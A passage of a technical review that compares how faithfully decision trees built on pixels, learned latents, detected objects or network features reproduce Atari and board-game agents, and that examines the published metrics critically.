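In all three games, switching from pixels to IMONet latents removed more leaves than the search did. In Space Invaders, the CART tree had 705 leaves on pixels and 375 on IMONet latents. The search then reduced the tree to 76 leaves, partly because, unlike CART, it penalizes extra leaves.

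Liu and colleagues never ran the search on pixels, so the table can't show how much of the difference between the first and last rows depends on having latents. A search on pixels might also have found a much smaller tree than CART did.

The comparison of methods at equal numbers of leaves, up to 30, uses only IMONet latents. The 80-pixel example suggests that latents should help most when trees are small. A curve for pruned pixel trees would have tested this directly.

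The difference between latents and pixels looks largest when measured by variance reduction per leaf. In Flappy Bird, this ratio is 0.00137 for the search on IMONet latents and 0.0000843 for CART on pixels, a factor of about 16, although the two trees reduce the variance by nearly the same amount. The paper's ratio of 0.0000144 for a linear-leaf tree on VAE latents in Assault looks like a misprint, because dividing the tree's variance reduction of 0.0420 by its 293 leaves gives 0.000143, about ten times as much.

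### Other measures give different answers

Liu and colleagues also report root mean squared error (RMSE), for which lower is better:

| Input and method | Flappy Bird | Space Invaders | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, CART | 0.169 | 0.210 | 0.259 |
| VAE, CART | 0.198 | 0.190 | 0.251 |
| IMONet, CART | 0.137 | 0.191 | 0.203 |
| IMONet, search | 0.134 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Pixels, best of six methods | 0.085 | 0.181 | 0.127 |

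With CART, IMONet latents give higher fidelity than pixels in all three games. With the best method for each input, however, pixels give higher fidelity in Flappy Bird and Assault. Both of these pixel trees have linear models in their leaves. The Flappy Bird tree has 612 leaves, each with one weight per input value, or about 30 million weights, so it is no easier to read than a neural network. But it shows that the 62-leaf tree misses some of the information that pixels contain about the advantages.

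Variance reduction doesn't capture this strength of the linear-leaf trees, because Liu and colleagues calculate it without the linear models. Even on that measure, the best Flappy Bird tree uses pixels. It is an M5 tree with a single number in each of its 1,144 leaves, and it scores 0.0959, compared with 0.0853 for the search on IMONet latents.

The order changes again under mean absolute error, which averages the errors without squaring them. In Assault, the error is lower for CART on pixels (0.093) than for the search on IMONet latents (0.115). It is also lower for pixels in Space Invaders, at 0.109 against 0.114 for latents. The pixel trees have the larger RMSE in both games, so although they are closer to the agent on average, they make some much larger mistakes.

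The two main measures also conflict in a way that ordinary definitions don't allow. If a tree predicts the average advantage in each leaf, and both measures use the same states, then

RMSE² + variance reduction = total variance of the advantages

The total depends only on the data, so it should be the same for every tree. For CART in Flappy Bird, however, it is 0.114 on pixels and 0.101 on IMONet latents, which is how IMONet can score slightly worse on variance reduction but clearly better on RMSE.

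Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have measured the variance in each leaf around the average of that leaf's test states instead of around the tree's prediction. With 5,000 test states and 1,007 leaves, each leaf receives about five on average. The average of five values lies close to those values even when the tree's prediction is wrong, so this calculation would favor large trees. RMSE avoids the problem because it compares the predictions directly with the agent's advantages.

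### Differences between runs

Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues report this variation as variances, so the standard deviations given here are their square roots. For CART in Assault, the variance reduction has a standard deviation of 0.022 on pixels and 0.016 on IMONet latents, but the averages differ by only 0.009. The difference is also smaller than one standard deviation of the IMONet result in Flappy Bird and Space Invaders, and the same is true of RMSE in all three games.

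The ordinary VAE's disadvantage is clearer. Under CART, its variance reduction is more than three standard deviations lower than that of pixels in Flappy Bird and about five lower in Space Invaders. The evidence that IMONet latents match pixels under CART is therefore stronger than the evidence that they beat pixels. If the published figures are mislabeled standard deviations, all these differences would be much larger than the noise.

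### Did the latent trees have extra information?

IMONet's encoder and the tree search both receive the recorded reward, but the pixel trees apparently did not. The materials for Liu and colleagues' human evaluation support this, describing the pixel tree's input as the action and the image.

In Flappy Bird, the target is Q(s, a) − V(s), which the agent computes from its observation and the action. If the recorded frame contains the full observation, the reward adds no information about the target, though it may still make the target easier for a small tree to predict. In Space Invaders and Assault, the target V(s′) + r − V(s) includes the reward r. The current frame and action may not determine r or the next state s′, so the reward can provide information about the target that is missing from the pixels.

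A rough calculation suggests this could matter. If one step in 20 gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, the reward has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which is close to the variance reduction of 0.0496 that CART on pixels achieves in Space Invaders. The real effect would be smaller if the agent had predicted the reward, because V(s) would already be high and would cancel part of r.

CART's fidelity was slightly lower with IMONet latents than with pixels in Flappy Bird, but higher in the two games whose target contains the reward. The reward could explain this pattern, but so could chance or other differences between the games. The ordinary VAE encodes only the frame, so its CART results are closer to a fair test of latents against pixels, provided CART didn't receive the reward separately. In those results, fidelity was lower with latents in two of the three games.

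### What the fidelity scores leave out

Each record contains one action and its advantage. The agent chose at random in only 1 percent of steps, so no more than about 500 of the 50,000 records in a game should come from random choices. To pick an action, the tree has to compare its predictions for several actions in the same state, but the data contain little evidence on the actions the agent rejected. A low error on the recorded advantages therefore does not guarantee that the tree would choose as the agent does. Liu and colleagues report neither action agreement nor the return a tree earns when it plays.

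They also do not mention keeping whole episodes together when dividing the records. Any leakage between training and test frames would have favored the large pixel trees, while access to the reward would have favored IMONet.

### Cascading trees learn their own features

Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *CDT*, tested learned features in a simpler setting, using a cascading decision tree that joins two soft trees. The *feature tree* sends each state to a leaf that contains several weighted sums of the original variables. The *decision tree* then splits on those sums to predict the action. Both trees train together on the agent's actions, so the sums keep whatever helps predict those actions.

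Reusing a few weighted sums saves parameters. If 15 splits each weigh 8 variables, they need 15 × 8 = 120 weights. If all 15 share two sums, they need 15 × 2 weights for the splits and 2 × 8 for the sums, or 46 in total. An actual cascading tree needs more, because each leaf of the feature tree has its own sums.

Ding and colleagues compared cascading trees with ordinary soft trees on the original state variables of Cart Pole and LunarLander. The agents were hand-written controllers, not neural networks. They recorded 10,000 episodes per game and trained each tree five times. They also converted the trees to hard ones by keeping only the largest weight in each split. The results for four of the trees were:

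| Game and tree | Parameters | Agreement, soft | Agreement, hard | Return, soft | Return, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, soft tree | 51 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 500 | 43 |
| Cart Pole, cascading tree | 38 | 95.4% | 83.8% | 500 | 498 |
| LunarLander, soft tree | 1,655 | 88.9% | 62.7% | 194 | −233 |
| LunarLander, cascading tree | 216 | 90.4% | 64.6% | 200 | 7 |

In LunarLander, the cascading tree matched the soft tree's agreement and return with about an eighth of the parameters, counted before the trees were converted. Both trees started from variables that contained everything the controller used, so the benefit came from making that information easier to use.

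The Cart Pole results show why the features survive conversion better. One simple controller pushes right when three times the pole's angle plus its angular velocity is above zero. A split that keeps only one of these variables can't follow that rule, but a converted cascading tree can, because each of its decision splits tests one learned sum that still combines both variables.

But the advantage was not consistent. One cascading tree for LunarLander fell to 35.9 percent agreement after conversion, while the smallest ordinary soft tree reached 54.8 percent. Conversion is also a poor way to make a hard tree, since CART can choose single-variable splits directly. Ding and colleagues did not include CART in the comparison.

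Ding and colleagues found that repeated training on the same data gave trees with noticeably different weights. In LunarLander, the distances between the weights of two trained trees were 0.53 and 0.63 for two sizes of cascading tree, compared with 0.83 and 1.01 between a trained tree and a random one. They conclude that imitation with trees is not a suitable way to interpret the original agent. Trees with different weights can still make similar decisions, so these distances don't measure how much the trees' behavior varies. But people who read two such trees could still explain the same agent differently.

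### Research since 2021

No later study seems to have fitted the same tree learner to both the pixels and the latent features of one agent, though a paper on another subject could include such a comparison. The closest later studies either change the learner along with the input or don't fit a tree to the pixels.

*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains an agent by comparing the current frame with prototypes, which are typical examples from the agent's play. In Super Mario Bros., a frame with Mario in front of a pipe might resemble prototypes in which the agent jumped over a pipe or a hole. For each action, ProtoX adds up these similarities, using a weight for each prototype and action, and predicts the action with the highest total.

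Its encoder is a VAE with an additional loss based on the agent's actions. The loss makes latents similar for frames that are close in time and share the same action, and moves them further apart for nearby frames with different actions. This encourages the encoder to keep small details that change the agent's decision, which reconstruction alone does not. A further layer can then group frames that look different but require the same action, such as those showing a pipe and a hole.

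Ragodos and colleagues use VIPER as a baseline for ProtoX and argue that VIPER works well only on structured data. ProtoX replaces both VIPER's input and its tree, so a difference in fidelity between the two methods would not show how much the latent features contributed. Ragodos and colleagues suggest that a decision tree could replace ProtoX's final linear layer, which would allow a more direct test.

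The Atari trees of Qian and colleagues use 16 features from the convolutional network inside the agent. If the agent chooses its action from these features alone, the encoder loss for its actions is zero, and any disagreement between the tree and the agent comes from the tree. Their Ms. Pac-Man trees earned almost exactly the same return as two of the agents. A third agent took the same action throughout, so a single leaf could reproduce it. Without a tree on pixels for comparison, these results can't show whether the features raised or lowered fidelity. The features also leave more of the agent unexplained than a VAE's would, since the agent's own visual processing produces them.

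## How faithful are trees built on sprites, detected objects and other extracted features?

A learned encoder is one of several ways to get features from a frame. Simple image processing, the game's memory and a trained object detector can supply positions and velocities, and the agent's own network can supply a short list of unnamed numbers. Trees built on these features often match the agent's action in 80 to 99 percent of states or earn nearly the same return. However, few studies report both measures, and none of the Atari studies discussed here fits a tree to the same agent's pixels for comparison.

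### Sprites from connected pixels

Sieusahai and Guzdial find objects in four steps:

1. Treat the most common color in the frame as background.
2. Join neighboring pixels of the same color into groups, called sprites.
3. Use each sprite's lowest and leftmost pixel coordinates as its position.
4. Subtract the sprite's previous position to get its velocity.

This procedure needs no training, so it cannot learn to ignore a small ball that adds little to reconstruction error. However, it can merge objects that touch. In Breakout, the ball and paddle have the same color, so when they touch, they become one new sprite and the tree loses the separate features of both. The method sorts identical sprites, such as the aliens in Space Invaders, by position. When one alien disappears, others can move up the list, so a feature that described one alien may then describe its neighbor.

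Sieusahai and Guzdial offer a proof that different frames always produce different sets of sprites. If so, the encoder loss would be zero for an agent that sees one frame at a time, and all disagreement would come from the tree. But the proof relies on the background pixels, which the algorithm discards. It also covers only single frames, whereas Atari agents usually receive several, and the sprite features keep only the latest change in position.

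### Agreement on 13 Atari games

The agents were Rainbow networks (deep Q-networks with several later improvements), each trained for a million steps. For every game, Sieusahai and Guzdial recorded 25 episodes that began with 0 to 24 "no-op" moves, in which the player does nothing. They fitted a decision tree with the default settings of the Python library scikit-learn and measured action agreement by fivefold cross-validation. They then tested on five more episodes that began with 25 to 29 no-ops.

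They also repeated both tests with *sticky actions*. At each step, with probability 0.25, the game repeats the previous action instead of taking the agent's choice, which makes episodes more varied. In these tests, the tree received the previous action as an extra feature.

| Game | Cross-validation | Cross-validation, sticky | Unseen episodes | Unseen episodes, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung Fu Master | 98.7% | 88.1% | 99.9% | 85.5% |
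| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.0% | 88.7% | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Q*bert | 97.5% | 91.8% | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Asterix | 95.7% | 91.2% | 95.7% | 66.9% |
| Gopher | 93.5% | 84.6% | 98.1% | 83.4% |
| Seaquest | 93.2% | 66.2% | 99.0% | 72.6% |
| Breakout | 92.3% | 85.6% | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| Pong | 90.3% | 82.4% | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| Atlantis | 89.5% | 81.6% | 96.2% | 90.0% |
| Demon Attack | 87.7% | 79.6% | 67.8% | 64.6% |
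| Star Gunner | 87.5% | 73.9% | 95.0% | 82.4% |
| Space Invaders | 78.9% | 78.0% | 99.5% | 65.3% |
| Boxing | 74.1% | 77.6% | 58.0% | 76.2% |

With sticky actions, average agreement in cross-validation fell from 90.5 percent to 82.3 percent, dropping in every game except Boxing and most sharply in Seaquest. Sieusahai and Guzdial attribute the drop to more varied data. Without sticky actions, episodes that differ only in a short wait at the start can follow nearly the same course, so a large tree can do well by memorizing them.

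Sieusahai and Guzdial do not report how many leaves their trees had, but the trees were probably large. By default, scikit-learn keeps splitting until each leaf contains only one action, and the published cross-entropies are consistent with this setting. Such leaves give every other action a probability of zero, which scikit-learn's scoring function used to replace with 10⁻¹⁵, so each mistake contributed a loss of 34.5. In Breakout, the tree disagreed with the agent in 7.7 percent of states, and 0.077 × 34.5 gives 2.66, the published value.

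They also leave out the two baselines that would show how hard the task was. One always predicts the agent's most common action, and the other predicts that the agent will repeat its last action. The second matters here because a paddle's velocity reveals the last move. The first three levels of the Breakout tree test only the paddle, and one of their rules is to keep moving left when already moving left. If an agent repeats its action in 90 percent of steps, this kind of rule can reach 90 percent agreement without using the ball's position.

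### Why Boxing fell and Space Invaders rose

On unseen episodes without sticky actions, agreement in Boxing dropped from 74.1 to 58.0 percent. Sieusahai and Guzdial suggest that the tree lacked features for the position of one object relative to another. A boxer should punch when the opponent is within reach, wherever the two stand in the ring. With only absolute positions, the tree has to learn this rule separately for each part of the ring, and it can't learn it for parts where no recorded fighting took place. The boxers' moving arms also create many different sprites, so there are few examples of each.

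These explanations cannot account for Space Invaders, where agreement rose from 78.9 to 99.5 percent. Agreement also rose in seven other games, which is unusual for a test on new data. The cross-entropies suggest that the two columns come from different models. A default tree is certain of every prediction, so each mistake adds heavily to its cross-entropy. In Pong, a default tree with 90.0 percent agreement should have a cross-entropy of about 3.45 on the unseen episodes, but the published value is 0.33. Most other games in the column show the same mismatch, whereas the sticky results for unseen episodes fit a default tree.

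The other model may be an ensemble of 100 trees, which Sieusahai and Guzdial built for a separate test that swaps sprite features. They say an ensemble and the single tree performed about equally well in the agreement tests, so they evidently ran both. The Asterix results are identical in the two tests, including the error margins, which suggests a copying mistake in the tables.

The jump in Space Invaders is therefore weak evidence that the tree learned a general rule. The published numbers for sticky actions are consistent with a single default tree in both tests, and under that condition agreement in Space Invaders fell from 78.0 to 65.3 percent on unseen episodes.

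### Object lists from the game's memory

Color grouping is crude, and a researcher who wants to study the tree alone can avoid it by reading the objects from the game itself. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, provide software that runs Atari games and lists the objects in each frame, with their category, position, size and color. It has two ways of finding them:

- The vision method filters the image by color and uses known limits on where each object can appear. In Pong, for example, the enemy's paddle has the same color as the score but stays inside the playing field.
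- The memory method reads the objects from the console's 128 bytes of memory. To find out which byte stores what, the developers tracked objects with the vision method and looked for bytes whose values changed with them. They also altered bytes and watched the picture change.

The memory method is on average about 50 times faster than the vision method and can follow objects that blink or pass behind others. Delfosse and colleagues scored it by F1, which combines the share of listed objects that are correct with the share of actual objects that are listed. Over seven games, it averaged 94 percent, compared with 31 percent for SPACE, a VAE-based detector that learns objects without labels, and 77 percent for SPOC, which adds motion cues to SPACE's training. The comparison somewhat favors the memory method because the reference object lists came from the vision method, which the same researchers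 designed for the same games.

The lists also contain enough information to play well, at least in the eight games tested. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the positions of moving objects in the last two frames. These agents did at least as well as PPO agents trained on pixels. But object lists can omit important information. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maze walls count as background, so a tree built on the list has no feature for the walls' positions.

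### INTERPRETER fits small trees to object lists

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduces INTERPRETER, which fits a tree to OCAtari's objects and prints it as a short Python program. It uses the DAgger loop, with VIPER's weights when the agent provides action values. It fits ten trees, collecting 10,000 game steps for each, and keeps the one that plays best.

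The main change is that CART receives the difference between every pair of coordinates as well as the original coordinates. For example, the difference between the ball's and the paddle's vertical positions shows whether the ball is above or below the paddle. A single split on this difference can follow a diagonal boundary. The differences also supply the relative positions that the sprite tree for Boxing lacked.

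The number of differences between pairs of features grows quickly as features are added. Seaquest has 172 object features, which make 172 × 171 / 2 = 14,706 pairs. INTERPRETER first removes features that never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle that only moves vertically. In Seaquest this leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs. Without this step, the computer ran out of memory on the games with the most objects.

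Kohler and colleagues limited the trees to 64 nodes, or about 32 leaves. These trees matched or beat the neural agent's return in six of eight Atari games. In Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, 16 nodes were enough. One printed program for Pong scored 15.5 out of a possible 21 with six "if" statements.

Small ordinary trees, which test one coordinate at a time, did not come close to the agents' returns. VIPER's ordinary tree for Pong reached a perfect score, but it needed 385 leaves and had velocities as features. Kohler and colleagues also found that VIPER's weighting brought no benefit over plain DAgger in the standard version of Pong, whereas Bastani and colleagues measured a large saving in their own version. Kohler and colleagues suggest that agents with poorly estimated action values, the use of differences, or the limit on leaves could explain the conflict.

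The results are better evidence of playing strength than of fidelity. Kohler and colleagues do not report action agreement for the Atari trees, and a tree that scores higher than its agent must sometimes act differently, unless the gap is due to luck. The neural agents also appear to have played from the same object lists as the trees. If so, the trees had access to everything the agents used, which would not be true for an agent that plays from pixels.

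They do report that, in a farming simulation, the tree reproduced every decision of a human expert's rule for applying fertilizer. This shows that the method can copy a short rule exactly, but the rule was much simpler than a neural network.

Tennis was the clearest failure among the Atari games. No tree with 16 to 64 nodes matched the agent there, although Kohler and colleagues elsewhere call the scores "comparable" in the two games where the trees fell short. The players change ends during the game, and the agent needs a different strategy on each side of the net. Kohler and colleagues therefore fitted a 32-node tree for each side and wrote a line of code to switch between them by comparing the players' vertical positions. Together, the two trees outperformed the single 64-node tree, which could also have used the difference in positions. The larger tree probably fell short because CART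 chooses splits greedily, and a split on the side of the net is of little use until later splits.

The differences can be harder to read than coordinates. Kohler and colleagues say the differences have natural meanings, such as a distance along one axis, and many do. But CART considers every pair, whether or not the difference means anything. For example, the printed program for Seaquest subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's vertical position and compares the result with 1.24.

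In a survey of 19 machine-learning practitioners, INTERPRETER's Pong program got the highest ratings for interpretability and trust among four types of policy. Participants were told they didn't have to read the policies carefully, so these ratings reflect first impressions more than understanding.

### What a trained detector costs

OCAtari works only for games whose memory or colors someone has already decoded. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replace its object lists with a trained detector. They build on SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), a design that splits an agent into stages whose outputs a person can inspect:

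1. A detector based on SPACE, trained with added motion cues, finds the objects and gives each a box and a list of latent features.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the objects into types by their latent features, and a tracker matches them between frames.
3. Fixed formulas compute relations such as distance and speed.
4. A neural network, trained with PPO, chooses an action from these relations.
5. ECLAIRE, a rule-extraction method, turns the network into "if–then" rules that vote on the action.

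The last stage produces a set of rules rather than a tree, so rules with conflicting actions can apply to the same state. Grandien and colleagues concede that their rule sets are hard to interpret because of these conflicts and because they contain many long rules.

They measured returns with true and detected objects, before and after extracting the rules. The table gives results for the setup that produced the best final rules in each game. This setup used a reduced list of relations for Pong and the full list for Boxing.

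| Policy | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Network, true objects | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Network, detected objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, true objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, detected objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |

A network trained on images scored 16.4 in Pong and 90.3 in Boxing. In Pong, detection lowered the score by 2.2 points and rule extraction by a further 2.4. Random play scores −20.7, so the final rules kept 88 percent of the network's advantage over random play. In Boxing, detection lowered the score by 28.0 points and rule extraction by another 13.2, so the rules kept 56 percent of that advantage.

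In Boxing, the rules lost 1.8 points when given true objects and 13.2 when given detected ones. Small errors in position may affect rules more than networks, since a slight error can push a value across a threshold. The losses at each stage therefore can't be measured separately and added up.

The detector's F-score didn't predict how much the agent's return would fall. The score was highest in Boxing, where the return fell most, and slightly lower in Pong, where the detector often missed the ball. An F-score measures how well the detector finds and classifies objects, but a Boxing agent also needs to know exactly how far away its opponent is. In Skiing, the detector mistook many trees on the slope for the player, so Grandien and colleagues expected it to be unsuitable for an agent. They left Skiing out of the later stages for this reason and because its rewards come too late for ordinary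 training.

The results depend heavily on the setup, and choosing the best setup after seeing the results makes the losses look smaller. With the full list of relations in Pong, the network on detected objects also scored 16.8, but the rules extracted from it scored −7.6. Each result is also an average over only five episodes. The networks on true and detected objects are different agents, so comparing them shows how much detection reduces playing strength, not how well the detected features explain an existing agent. Only the step from network to rules imitates a fixed agent, and Grandien and colleagues report how this step affects return but not how often the rules and the network choose the same action.

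### Slot attention as an alternative detector

Grandien and colleagues suggest *slot attention* as a possible replacement for the detector. Like MONet, it divides an image among a fixed number of slots, but it fills them all at once instead of in sequence. Each slot starts as a list of random numbers. Over several rounds, the slots compete for parts of the image, and each slot's numbers are updated from the parts assigned to it. A decoder then rebuilds the image from the slots, which lets the system train without labels.

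A tree needs the slots to keep their order, but when slots are initialized randomly, the ball may be in slot 2 in one frame and slot 5 in the next. A tracker can match the slots from frame to frame, or they can be put in a fixed order, as SCoBots does when it sorts objects of the same type by their distance from the player. Even then, the numbers inside a slot would be unnamed latent features, and they would have the rotation problem of an ordinary VAE unless the training included something to fix their directions.

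A test like the one for SCoBots could show whether slot attention would help. The most informative version would keep the agent fixed and fit the same kind of tree to true objects, SPACE objects and slots. Comparing how often each tree agrees with the agent would then directly measure how much fidelity is lost with each detector.

### Features from the agent's own network

The agent's network already contains a compact description of each frame. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, take 16 features from the part of the network that processes images. Their method extends SILVER, an earlier approach for tasks with two actions and named features. It fits a surrogate to a small number of states near the boundaries between actions:

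1. Record the agent's play and compute a *Shapley value* for each feature in each state. This is the feature's average contribution to the agent's output, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added.
2. Group the states into as many clusters as there are actions, according to their Shapley values.
3. For each pair of clusters, find the state whose Shapley values are closest to equally far from the two cluster centers.
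4. Ask the agent which action it would take in each of these states, and fit a tree or a regression model to the answers.

Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions, so there are 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs of actions and 36 training states. RoadRunner has 18 actions and 153 pairs. A tree fitted to 36 states can have at most 36 leaves, which keeps it small. But the sample doesn't reflect how often the agent meets each situation, and any action the agent never chooses in those 36 states will be missing from the tree.

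Asking the agent for the action makes the labels correct, but the states may still not lie on real decision boundaries. The clusters group states by how the features contribute, so a cluster need not correspond to one action. A state can also be equally far from two cluster centers and close to neither.

ReShap, the later method of Qian and colleagues, fits the surrogate to every state in 1,000 recorded episodes instead of selecting boundary states. It uses the same kind of image features. It still computes Shapley values, but only to describe which features the agent relies on. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's. Logistic regression predicts a probability for each action from weighted sums of the features. Linear regression predicts the action's number and rounds it. A2C is closely related to the A3C algorithm.

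| Game and agent | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, deep Q-network | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, deep Q-network | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, deep Q-network | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

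Linear regression fails because action numbers are only labels. If it predicts action 4 for one state and action 12 for another, it predicts action 8 for the state halfway between them, even though action 8 may be unrelated to both.

The trees did better on the unnamed features of the two Atari games than on LunarLander's eight named quantities, such as height and velocity. This doesn't mean that unnamed features are better for trees in general, because the LunarLander tree starts from the original state and has to reproduce computation that the Atari agents' networks have already done.

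The Atari agents may also have been easy to copy. The A2C agents in both games took a single action throughout, so the table leaves them out. In the tree for the Ms. Pac-Man PPO agent, one leaf only three splits from the root holds 76,141 recorded states, and the agent took action 7 in 99.7 percent of them. That leaf's list of classes includes only four of the nine actions.

The test episodes may not have been very new either. Qian and colleagues used deterministic agents and a version of Ms. Pac-Man without sticky actions, which repeat the previous action at random. Episodes could therefore differ only in the number of no-op moves at the start, which the standard software limits to 30. Many of the 1,000 recorded episodes are probably exact copies, and new episodes would mostly repeat them. A large tree could match the agent's return by memorizing a few dozen games. Adding sticky actions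 would test for this, as it did for the sprite trees.

The features are also specific to one network. Qian and Zhao's tree for a Ms. Pac-Man PPO agent first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, while the ReShap tree for the same game and algorithm first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Feature numbers and scales don't correspond between networks, so nobody can tell from the trees alone whether the two agents play alike.

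### When agreement and return diverge

Both studies found some surrogates that agreed with the agent often but performed poorly, and others that agreed less often but earned more than the agent. In Qian and Zhao's experiments, a logistic regression for the Ms. Pac-Man PPO agent agreed with it in 82.9 percent of states but played badly. A tree for the deep Q-network in RoadRunner agreed in only 54.7 percent of states but earned more than the agent. In the ReShap experiments, the tree for the LunarLander deep Q-network agreed with it in 78.0 percent of states but earned less than half its return. Logistic regression agreed in 73.0 percent of states and earned almost twice as much as the agent.

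A tree can match the agent's actions in most states and still play poorly if it differs in the few states that matter, as in the game that Bastani and colleagues constructed.

A surrogate can play well despite low agreement with the agent if several actions have the same effect. RoadRunner's 18 actions include combinations of moving and firing. If "right" and "right and fire" did the same thing in most states, an agent that always picked the first and a tree that picked each half the time would agree only 50 percent of the time but earn the same return. A surrogate can also outplay a weak agent by making different choices. This seems likely for the logistic regression in LunarLander, since Qian and colleagues describe the LunarLander agent as one of their weaker ones.

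If the actions are equivalent, merging them before computing agreement would give a fairer score. But if the surrogate has found a better strategy, it explains the agent poorly, however well it plays. Neither study breaks agreement down by action, so it is unclear which case applies to the RoadRunner tree.

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary check. That makes sense for choosing a replacement controller, but agreement should come first when the aim is to explain the agent.

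### Patterns discovered in board games

Training can also produce features that people can read. In *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games*, Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2023) fit trees to agents for 43 board games. Their features are small patterns on the board around a possible move. For example, one pattern might match any move that places a stone between two white stones.

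Training starts with simple patterns that check a single position. As the agent plays against itself, the system combines existing patterns into larger ones and adds them to the list. Each pattern φ_i has the value 1 if it matches move a in position s, and 0 otherwise. The agent adds up the weights θ_i of the matching patterns to get a score for the move:

z(s, a) = Σ_i θ_i φ_i(s, a)

It then turns the scores of all legal moves into probabilities:

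π(s, a) = exp(z(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(z(s, b))

where b runs over the legal moves. Training takes as few as 100 or 200 games. The agents generally don't reach the strength of the best neural networks, but the method works for many games without much computing power.

This agent is already a simple formula, and the tree's purpose is to select the patterns that matter. Many of the patterns overlap, so their weights are misleading when read one at a time. Soemers and colleagues distinguish overlaps by their cause. Some follow from logic, since a large pattern can match only where its parts do. Others follow from the rules of a game. In chess, a pawn moves diagonally only to capture, so "diagonal pawn move" and "diagonal pawn move onto an enemy piece" always match together. Still others come from how the agent plays. Search-based players almost always open tic-tac-toe in the center, so some patterns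 hardly ever occur on the second move.

When two patterns overlap, a tree can split on one and ignore the other, which makes the explanation shorter. But if they overlap because of habitual play, the choice between them is arbitrary, and the two patterns may lead to different predictions when an opponent plays an unusual opening.

Board games also need a different kind of output from Atari games. A tree that picks a move from the position alone would have to choose among hundreds or thousands of possible moves, and the legal ones change every turn. Soemers and colleagues instead give the tree a position and one possible move, and the tree rates that move. The same rule can then apply anywhere on the board. RAMi's trees also take the action as an input.

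What the tree should predict for each move is less obvious. Suppose three legal moves have scores of 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The best move has a probability of 0.82. If the second move also scored 2.5, the first move's probability would fall to 0.48, even though the patterns around it were the same. A tree whose input describes only one move gets the same input in both cases, so it can't predict the probability exactly, however large it is. It could instead predict the score, which depends only on the move's own patterns. Even when the features are readable and complete, a tree can be unfaithful if it predicts a quantity that depends on moves outside its input, which is why Soemers and colleagues compare several kinds of output.

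## Can people read a split on a latent feature?

Someone has to work out what a latent feature tracks, usually by looking at decoded images, whereas coordinates and board patterns already have known meanings. The evidence that people can do this comes from one game, Flappy Bird. The studies that tested whether explanations help people predict an agent's actions used features that already had names.

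### Varying one latent at a time

A *latent traversal* shows what a single latent does to the picture. Liu and colleagues made theirs in four steps:

1. Encode 1,000 random frames and average their latents, which gives one list of 48 values.
2. Choose one latent and hold the other 47 at their averages.
3. Move the chosen latent from its lowest value in the data to its highest.
4. Decode the list at each step and compare the images.

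In Flappy Bird, varying the first latent of the third slot, Z3,1, changed the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar. Varying the third latent of the second slot, Z2,3, changed the length of the left pillar.

The result of a traversal can depend on the frame it starts from. Suppose a decoder draws the bird at a height of z₁ × z₂, measured from the middle of the screen. If z₂ averages 0, a traversal of z₁ from the average frame shows no movement. As z₁ increases, the bird rises if the starting frame has z₂ = 1 and falls if it has z₂ = −1. Someone who sees only one traversal could therefore give z₁ the wrong name or none. Repeating the traversal from several real frames would expose the problem.

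A name such as "distance from the pillar" also leaves out the threshold. Marking the threshold on the row of images would show a reader how near the pillar the bird must be to count as close.

### Decoding the two sides of a split

Liu and colleagues illustrate a split by averaging the latents of all the states in each branch and decoding each average into a picture. If the split tests a latent from the bird's slot, they draw only what that slot contains. For the split on Z3,1, one picture showed the bird closer to the upper pillar. They then drew one real state from each branch as a check.

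These pictures show how the two groups of states differ, which isn't always what the split tests. If the bird tends to be near the upper pillar just as it reaches the gap, the two averages will also differ in how far away the pillar is. A viewer can't tell from the pictures which difference the tree used. A traversal avoids this confusion because it changes only one latent.

An average can also describe a state that never occurs. If half the states in a branch have a high gap and half have a low one, the decoded average may show a gap in the middle. Several real frames from each branch would show this variety, but one frame from each, as in the Flappy Bird example, is too few.

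### Reading one rule from Flappy Bird

In one published rule, the tree predicts an advantage of 0.23 when the action is "down," Z3,1 is at least 0.12, and Z3,4 is at least 0.71.

The first two conditions make sense together. High values of Z3,1 appear to mean that the bird is close to the upper pillar, where moving down avoids a crash. Liu and colleagues do not say what Z3,4 means, so the last condition is only a threshold on an unexplained feature. A typical complete rule has about twice as many conditions to interpret, because a tree with 62 leaves needs an average of at least log₂ 62 (about six) tests per leaf.

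The predicted advantage of 0.23 for "down" also needs interpretation. This agent almost always takes its best action, so by the usual definition no action should have an advantage much above zero. The value would make sense if V(s) were the plain average of the two action values. "Down" would then be worth 0.46 more than the other action, compared with a reward of 1 for passing a pillar. The tree's typical error in this game is 0.134, so the prediction is rough.

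Liu and colleagues point out that the rule agrees with how the game works. This agreement makes the reading plausible, but readers are likely to accept a sensible rule without checking it. A test on new frames would show whether the reading is right.

### What 12 practitioners recognized

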